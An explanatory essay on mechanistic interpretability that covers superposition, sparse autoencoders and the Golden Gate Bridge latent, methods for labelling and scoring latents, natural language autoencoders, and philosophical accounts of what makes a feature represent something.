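# Assigning meaning to the internal features of neural networks

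## Features and what it means for one to represent something

A large language model is a neural network that uses billions of learned numbers to compute what text is likely to follow its input. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not decide what the learned numbers come to do. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find this out after training by examining the network's activity as it processes text. In much of this work, researchers isolate a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, then label it in ordinary words, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Anyone with access to the model can check the pattern by arithmetic. The label is a claim about meaning, and it raises a problem that philosophers of mind have long studied in brains: how a physical state can be about something outside itself, and what determines which thing it is about.

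### Tokens, layers and directions

Before a model computes anything, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The model swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the word "bank" can come to reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Each part adds its output to what was there already. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this (leaving out a rescaling step) as

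h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h stands for the vectors that enter the layer and h″ for those that leave it. The running sum has a name, the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation vector.

One can picture an activation vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each entry, such as a large weight to the first, a small one to the second and a negative one to the third. To find how far an activation vector x lies along a direction d, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a single number, d · x. A neuron is the simplest case, a direction that runs along one axis and so picks out one entry. Many researchers use the word "neuron" only for the hidden units of the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number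 separately and so makes the individual axes special. Nothing in the residual stream singles out the axes in that way, so there is little reason to expect individual entries there to mean anything on their own.

A direction in a network's internal vector space may represent a concept. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of word vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction in the space corresponded to gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this and similar findings as support for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent things as directions. Barez and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have their own direction,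 and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons would be easier to interpret if each responded to only one kind of input. Some neurons in image models do, such as the curve detectors that researchers have studied in great detail, but in language models such neurons seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also gives an example from vision, a neuron in the classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input are called polysemantic.

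The leading explanation for why some neurons respond to several properties of the input is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when properties outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each, so some neurons have to respond to more than one. A network can represent the extra properties because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, they interfere with one another. When one is active, a measurement along its neighbours gives a small false reading.

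Elhage and colleagues showed when it is worth representing more quantities than a network has dimensions, despite the risk of interference. They trained tiny networks to compress five input quantities, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the quantities were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each quantity was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. Most things a text can be about are rare in this way, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which few sentences mention.

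Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the token after A correctly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both, and it would be a mistake to interpret that neuron as a faulty detector of A.

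### The sparse autoencoder

If meaning lies along directions, and the directions outnumber the axes, someone has to find them. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active units out of a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time the mid-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how active each unit i is on an activation vector x:

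fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned direction, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number by zero. A unit therefore stays silent unless x lies far enough along eᵢ. The second layer, the decoder, gives each unit a direction dᵢ of its own and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

with c a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

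loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions, without using fewer units. Penalising the number of active units would be more natural, but small adjustments don't change that number, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

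Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million units. Fewer than 300 units were active on a typical token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the units in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

A latent is one unit of the hidden layer together with its decoder direction, written (fᵢ, dᵢ) in the notation above. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way, with fᵢ(x) as the latent's activity on an input x and fᵢ(x)dᵢ as its contribution to the rebuilt vector.

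The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, regardless of what the text is about or what the model goes on to do with the vector. That latents so often look meaningful is therefore an empirical finding about language models, and it could have turned out otherwise. Because the loss ignores how the model uses the vector, a latent is at best an estimate of some pattern the model itself uses. Two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization can learn substantially different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes how a broad latent in a small SAE splits into several finer ones in a larger SAE. Whether two latents count as the same also depends on whether one compares their directions or their activations. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two latents can have exactly the same direction yet never be active together,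 and that two others can be orthogonal yet have activations that rise and fall together, with perfect reconstruction in both cases. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The most familiar latent is number 31164353 in the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and described in May 2024. Almost all of its strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active latent, on average, on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and it responded to photographs of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges.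 When the researchers held the latent at ten times its normal maximum, an intervention known as steering, Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet is now an old model, but few latents have been publicly documented in such detail, so this one is a good test for any theory of what latents mean.

### Two uses of the word "feature"

Templeton and colleagues call this latent a feature, as they do every unit in the hidden layer of their autoencoder. A page earlier, when explaining the linear representation hypothesis, they use "feature" for the meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions. The same word therefore refers both to a component that represents something and to what is represented.

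Elhage and colleagues use "feature" in two senses. They write that an ideal neuron would respond only to "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", where the feature is a property of the image. They also write that curve detectors appear reliably in vision models "and so are a feature", where the feature is part of the network. They knew the notion was unsettled and considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second was any property that humans understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might detect before anyone understood it. They settled, without much conviction, on the third: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

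Later writers have not agreed on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions and components of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level at which to study a network. *Position* (2025) uses the word for the activation that a single latent computes. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. It is reasonable to look for such structures, but a drawback of this definition is that it excludes directions that correspond to no concept. Anyone who calls a direction a feature has therefore already claimed that it has a meaning.

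In the 2024 essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams traces the confusion to interpretability researchers' use of "feature" for both the vehicle and the content of a representation, which philosophers routinely distinguish. The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, such as ink lines on a map, the firing of a group of cells, or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a coastline, a predator, or a bridge.

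The simplest way to avoid confusion is to use a separate word for each concept. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network, usually a direction, that may have a meaning. A property is something outside the feature that the feature may represent, such as being written in Arabic script or being about a certain bridge. A latent is a researcher's estimate of a feature, and a label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

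Distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content matters in practice because the two need different evidence. Finding the layer of an image classifier that holds the curve detectors locates a vehicle. But locating a vehicle, however carefully, can't establish its content, such as whether the classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. An SAE likewise produces millions of candidate vehicles without determining their contents. Confusing the two does the most harm when a label sounds alarming. "The model has a deception feature" might mean that some direction is active on stories about liars, that the model represents deception, or that the model deceives. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents that they labelled in this way, warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

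### What a claim about content adds

A report that latent 31164353 is active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge describes a correlation, perhaps a very tight one, but many tight correlations involve no representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. Philosophers call this natural information. If a drought produces an extra ring, the number of rings tracks the tree's age slightly less well, but the rings do not misrepresent it.

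Fred Dretske spoke of one state indicating another. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state indicates that something is so only if it is so, which means a state cannot indicate falsely. Representations can be false, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) likewise distinguishes them from information, which is always true. For example, the belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others. To be either, it must be about a particular condition, in this case today's being sunny. Many philosophers go further and hold that a state that could not misrepresent anything would not represent anything either.

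Information is also too plentiful to serve as content. The standard measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines for two variables X and Y as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The quantity is the same in both directions. If the latent carries information about whether a text concerns the bridge, then the subject of the text carries exactly as much information about the latent, and nobody supposes that a paragraph in a guidebook represents a unit in an autoencoder. The latent must also carry information about San Francisco, suspension bridges, tourism and the colour orange, since all of these tend to come up in the same texts. Yetman makes the point with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and it carries information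 about the ink in stock at the printing works, but it represents only the streets. To get from information to representation, Yetman requires in addition that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Those conditions look to what happens downstream of a state as well as to what produces it, and whether a theory of content should do so is a matter of dispute.

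A claim about what a feature represents adds a standard that the feature's activity can meet or fail to meet. Suppose a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge is also weakly active on a paragraph about another San Francisco landmark. A description of when the latent is active would simply include that paragraph. If the latent represents the bridge, the activity looks like a mistake, or perhaps a faint and unconfident guess. If it represents the sights of San Francisco, with the bridge as the prime example, the latent is working as it should. Templeton and colleagues mention several possible causes of such weak activations, including low model confidence, interference from neighbouring directions, and a label that slightly misstates what the latent does, but the record of activations is the same whichever of these is right.

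A feature may also have no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what gives it one content rather than another, and says philosophers have tended to concentrate on the second. The first is easy to overlook in machine learning, because practitioners tend to call almost any intermediate state of a network a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, called that outlook "utterly vacuous". A feature may instead have content that no human language has a word for, in which case every short label for it will be somewhat wrong.

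### What would make a label correct

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They list four relations that could determine what a direction in activation space represents: its relation to inputs, to outputs, to examples in the training data, or to other representations in the same network. Each option has had defenders in the older debate about mental representation.

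Researchers who need a criterion today tend to combine inputs and outputs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), for example, uses a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating that part changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. A label that fails this test is doubtful, but several labels can pass it together. Any text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge also mentions a famous landmark in San Francisco and a large suspension bridge, and it nearly always contains some version of the bridge's name. A model that produces more text about any one of these will tend to produce more about the others.

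At least four labels fit most observations of latent 31164353: the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge's name, San Francisco landmarks with the bridge foremost, and large suspension bridges with this one foremost. The labels differ on whether they cover unusual cases, such as a text that describes the bridge without naming it, or a café named after it. Which label is correct is a mostly theoretical question for a bridge, but for a latent labelled "deception" it determines whether an alarm built on that latent would go off when a model deceives its user or when it summarises a spy novel. The problem is to identify which facts about the model or its surroundings make one label correct and the others incorrect.

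## How researchers label a feature from the inputs that activate it

Researchers produce most published labels for latents by running a model over a large body of text, recording where each latent is active, and looking for what those places have in common. The passages on which a latent is most active are called its top-activating examples, and its label is usually a one-sentence summary of passages like these. People can't write summaries by hand for millions of latents, so a language model writes them, and a second model often tests them.

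### From a corpus to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the procedure that many later studies have used. They ran ten million tokens of general text through two open models, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent was active. The choice of text affected how many latents were active at all. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active on this sample, but only 1% were never active on text closer to the SAE's training data.

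For each latent, they then chose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and noted how strongly it was active. They gave these to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and asked it to describe the pattern. A model in this role is called an explainer. The labels scored about as well as labels written by a person. At their prices, labelling a million latents would cost about $200.

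Paulo and colleagues illustrate the steps with a latent that was active in passages containing "will return to about its", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also included a return, a reversal, or a shift in position, state or context. The label is reasonable but inexact. In "a return of responsibility", "return" is a noun, and the label's opening words cover movement of any kind, while all four passages are about going back.

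The label also depends on which examples the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the examples that activated the feature most strongly, it wrote short, specific labels that fitted strong activations well but often failed on weak ones. Examples drawn from the whole range of activation strengths led to labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

### Predicting activity from a label

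Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the first widely used way to score a label in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked on single neurons, and other researchers later applied the method to latents. The idea is that a good label should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict when it will be active. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a label for each neuron. Given only that label and some text, it then predicted the neuron's activity at every token, a step called simulation.

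*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the numbers for one version of this test. The researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, rescale the activity to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and pick the 20 fragments with the strongest activity. GPT-4 sees five of these and writes a label. The cheaper GPT-3.5 then simulates the activity on ten other fragments, five with strong activity and five chosen at random from those with any activity. If aₜ is the true activity at token t and sₜ the simulated activity, the score is the correlation between them over all the tokens:

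r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated activity rises and falls exactly in proportion to the true activity, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

Bills and colleagues published labels for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Just over 1,000 labels, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. One likely reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, so no short label could fit them.

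A high score can also mislead. A latent's precision, relative to a label, is the share of its activations that fit the label. Its recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate it. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, discusses a latent that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". (EleutherAI uses "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the label as the detector.) Under the label "the word 'stop'", the latent has perfect precision but poor recall, since most uses of "stop" don't activate it. But researchers choose test fragments that activate the latent, so nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't", and a simulator given the overly broad label will score very well.

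*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels from Bills and colleagues more strictly, by checking whether each neuron was active on every text that fitted its label and on no others. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates. OpenAI had warned that high-scoring labels could perform badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they were "simply describing a correlation".

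### Testing a label against a property

Bricken and colleagues found a way to test a few labels without relying on a language model's judgement. Their best-known case is a latent from a one-layer model that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic characters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a program can recognise them. For each token s, the researchers estimated

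log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which measures how much likelier the token is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. This number served as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property. Arabic script accounted for 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, roughly 600 times its overall share. Precision was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activity was above 5.

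Recall was weaker. In a random sample, the latent did not activate on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent activated there instead. When the tokenizer split an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent typically activated only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the proxy was 0.74, which reflects both precision and recall.

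When a latent and a proxy disagree, the proxy may be wrong. Bricken and colleagues also studied a latent for DNA sequences, using a proxy that detected strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The latent was also active on sequences broken up by spaces or punctuation, which the proxy missed, so these activations were not errors. A more serious limitation is that few properties have a usable proxy. The researchers chose these latents because they were easy to test, and noted that it would be hard to build a proxy for other properties, such as text about fantasy games.

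Templeton and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, since no block of Unicode corresponds to references to a bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, grade about 1,000 activations of this latent and of three others chosen for their simple labels. A grade of 0 meant that the label was unrelated to the passage, 1 that it was vaguely or distantly related, 2 that it was loosely related or related only to nearby words, and 3 that it cleanly identified the highlighted text. The labels fitted strong activations very well and weaker ones less well. For example, the latent labelled "transit infrastructure" was strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for which parts.

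Because the grading started from activations, it measured precision and barely tested recall. Measuring recall requires an unbiased sample of text that fits the label, and Templeton and colleagues had no good way to generate one. They did run a small check of recall, using the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

The researchers tested another latent on inputs they wrote themselves. It was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which suggested several labels. The same misspelling activated it in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. A misspelling in an English sentence did not activate it, so it wasn't a general detector of typos. It was also active on division by zero, which involves no typo. They labeled it "errors in code". Each new input fit one plausible label but not another, and a list of top-activating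 examples may contain no such inputs.

Researchers have largely stopped using the Arabic-script test and the four-point rubric. Proxies such as the Arabic-script test worked for too few properties, and the rubric ignored passages that don't activate the latent. Most researchers now score labels using both passages that activate the latent and passages that don't.

### Asking which passages activate a latent

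EleutherAI described the most common of these methods, detection and fuzzing, in July 2024. Detection tests whether a label picks out the right kind of passage. A language model (the scorer) reads the label and a handful of passages, then decides which passages activate the latent. Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right words. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the label describes the marked tokens.

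For the latent with the label about movement and return, the scorer in Paulo and colleagues' illustration receives five new fragments: "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was", "game species were driven", "baritone Christopher Dylan" and "except for students entering". It judges the first three active and the other two inactive. A common way to turn such answers into a score is balanced accuracy:

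BA = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Guessing would score 0.5, while the score here is 1 if the latent really is active on exactly the first three fragments. The label's loose wording seems to help, since "driven" fits "directional movement" better than it fits "return". But the scorer also accepted "regression", which is neither a preposition nor a verb. A label that is partly wrong can therefore get a perfect score if the scorer applies it loosely.

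In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that did not activate the latent and 100 that did, taking ten of the latter from each tenth of the latent's range of activity. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 by simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. The rank correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two cheaper methods, one based on text similarity and the other on how well the label helps a model predict the passage, had much lower correlations of 0.32 and 0.34.

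The inactive passages help, but they test recall only weakly when researchers choose them at random. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000 and its label fits that passage and nine others. Its recall is 10%, so the label is far too broad. Yet fewer than one inactive passage in 1,000 fits the label, and a random sample of 100 will probably contain none. A perfect scorer would accept every active passage, reject nearly every inactive one, and give this bad label a balanced accuracy above 0.99. EleutherAI recognised the problem and proposed harder cases, such as passages that activate a latent with a similar direction. It also gave a model the label and asked it to write passages that would activate the latent. For a significant fraction of labels, the new passages did not activate the latent.

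### What a score depends on

Scores can also reflect details of the test that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their labels. In active passages, the software marked only the tokens with fairly strong activity. In inactive passages, it set the number of marks by counting every active token in the active passages, however weak the activity, so inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that counted the marks, given the number used in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

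When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance but the accuracy of a Llama scorer barely moved, which suggests that the scorer wasn't counting marks. Still, a score is weak evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can match it. Chen proposes that a scorer should have to beat every such rule, and should stop beating them when given another latent's label. On fresh text for 49 latents, activity simulated by a commercial model named Jev had an average correlation with the true activity of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. Labels written from examples therefore carry information about their own latents, but they leave most of the activity unexplained.

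A separate problem is that scores are unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label one at a time. They measured stability as

ICC = σ²(between latents) / ( σ²(between latents) + σ²(within a latent) )

where σ² stands for variance. An ICC near 1 means that each latent keeps its score when conditions change, and an ICC near 0 means that the scores reveal nothing lasting about individual latents. For simulation, rewording the labels gave an ICC of 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other, so the score responds to what a label means and not just to its phrasing. A new random draw of examples gave an ICC of about zero on both. The ten latents that scored best on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, and the same was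 true of detection, the most stable method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Average scores stayed fairly steady throughout, which makes the problem easy to miss.

Some recent work chooses passages more carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each label on up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of activity. It tests the label on active passages, random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder cases in which a latent with a similar direction is active. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer sorts 50 documents, including some that do not activate the latent, by how strongly they activate it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) does without labels and uses intruder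 detection, in which a model tries to find the one inactive passage in a group of active ones. Success shows that the active passages have something recognisable in common, but not what it is.

### Training a model to describe activations

Since 2025, several groups have tried to skip the examples and train a language model to put activations into words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do this for single latents. They take the latent's decoder direction, scale it to length 1, and add it to the model's activation vectors partway through a fixed prompt that asks for a description:

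h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the original vector, v the scaled direction, n the average length of the vectors at that point, and α a strength, usually 0.2. They then train the later layers of the model to produce the latent's label from Neuronpedia. After training on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and labels, the model can describe latents that were not in its training data without being given any text examples.

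The trained model's descriptions often differ from the labels based on examples. For latents sampled from across the SAE, a language model judge rated the two as agreeing in 52% to 56% of cases in the best setup. For a late layer of the smallest model tested, agreement was between 4% and 7%. These conditions favoured agreement, because Meng and colleagues had filtered out latents whose existing labels looked poor. Disagreement does not show which description is wrong. For latent 14949, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's is "forever". In every passage, the latent activates most strongly on the word "forever", which favours the narrower label only if the strongest activations are the ones that matter.

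Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a describer without using any labels for latents. Their system has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

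‖h − R(z)‖²

so the verbalizer learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) thus describes everything in an activation vector together, whereas a label describes one latent. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the preceding text, after which the reconstructions typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the vectors. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

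The NLA's descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme of a text were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training even as the reconstructions improved. This can happen because a false detail on the right theme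 can still help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted single statements, deleting a true one usually worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting a false one on a related theme worsened it more than deleting an irrelevant one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be accurate or even legible.

NLA descriptions generally agreed well with the SAE latents active at the same token, though the researchers found this hard to measure because the descriptions tended to be more specific. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods could be picking up the same correlations. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) similarly argues that when a description mentions something, this shows only that the verbalizer wrote about it, not that the rest of the network uses it.

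### The shared assumption

Meng and colleagues object that labels based on examples describe what the examples have in common, not what the latent represents. But their own model learned to write labels from such descriptions, and they judge it by how well its labels agree with them. NLAs are further removed from examples, but they too start from summaries of the input, and researchers check their individual statements mainly against the input text. Apart from exceptions such as labels based on the words that a latent makes the model more likely to produce, these methods all rely in practice on the assumption that a feature means what its activating inputs have in common.

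But several labels can fit the same inputs, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Both "forever" and "lasting, enduring, eternal states" fit the passages that most strongly activate latent 14949, and collecting more passages like these will not show which one the latent represents.

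## Correlation, causation and law between inputs and features

Suppose a feature is active on nearly every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge in some collection of text, and on hardly any others. The match could be a coincidence. The feature could also be responding to the words "San Francisco", which passages about the bridge usually contain. Or the match could reflect a regularity that would also hold for passages nobody has written yet. A researcher who labels the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" assumes such a regularity, often with the match as the only evidence.

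### Three relations and their tests

A property correlates with a feature in a sample if the feature is active more often on inputs with the property than on inputs without it. Counting is enough to establish this, as when Bricken and colleagues worked out how many of the tokens that activated a latent were in Arabic script.

A property of the input causally affects a feature if changing the property would change the feature's activity. The usual test is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in the property and, as nearly as possible, in nothing else. Munigety built such pairs for GPT-2 small. In each prompt, two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The two prompts in a pair had the same word order, place and object but different names, so any difference in the model's activity came from the names.

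A nomic, or lawful, relation holds in cases outside the sample, including cases that never occur, so it supports claims about what would have happened. Researchers can test for one by writing inputs unlike those that suggested the label, predicting the feature's activity on them, and checking the predictions. Success supports a law without proving it. Munigety tested the name features on unfamiliar places and objects, new names and reworded prompts. Even where the features' activity persisted, their effects on the model's answer weakened considerably. A relation between inputs and a feature can therefore be more robust than the relation between that feature and the model's output.

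### A count over a million passages

In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, 100 of which are about the bridge. A feature is active on 90 of those and on 30 of the other passages.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the bridge | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not concern it | 30 | 999,870 | 999,900 |
| Total | 120 | 999,880 | 1,000,000 |

precision = 90 / 120 = 0.75

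recall = 90 / 100 = 0.9

The correlation is strong, with a coefficient of about 0.82. The feature and the subject coincide in 90 passages. If they were independent, we would expect them to coincide in about 0.01 passages (120 × 100 / 1,000,000).

The count does not show what causes the feature to activate. Perhaps all 90 passages that activate it contain the phrase "Golden Gate", while the ten that do not activate it use "the bridge" or "the crossing" instead. The phrase alone may then be activating the feature. If so, deleting the phrase would deactivate the feature even if the passage were still about the bridge, and inserting it into a recipe would activate the feature. Testing this requires editing the passages.

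Nor does the count establish a law. With 120 active passages, the underlying precision probably lies between 0.67 and 0.82, and a bigger corpus would narrow that range, but only for text of the same kind. Precision also depends on how common the subject is. Write p for the share of passages that concern the bridge, r for the recall, and q for the share of other passages that activate the feature. Then

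precision = rp / ( rp + q(1 − p) )

Here r is 0.9 and q is 30 / 999,900, or about 0.00003. If r and q stayed the same, the precision would be 0.997 if one passage in 100 were about the bridge and 0.03 if only one in a million were, even though the feature would be the same in both cases. On a real travel website q would rise too, because other San Francisco landmarks would come up more often. Precision therefore depends on the body of text as well as the feature, so a figure measured on one body of text may not hold for another.

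### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske wanted a notion of information that coincidences could not satisfy. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, defines it as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. His example is a fuel gauge, which carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of there being some is 1. For a feature, r is its being active, s is the passage and F is the property of concerning the bridge. It is odd to talk about what a feature already knows, so k is better read here as background facts about the kind of text the model is processing.

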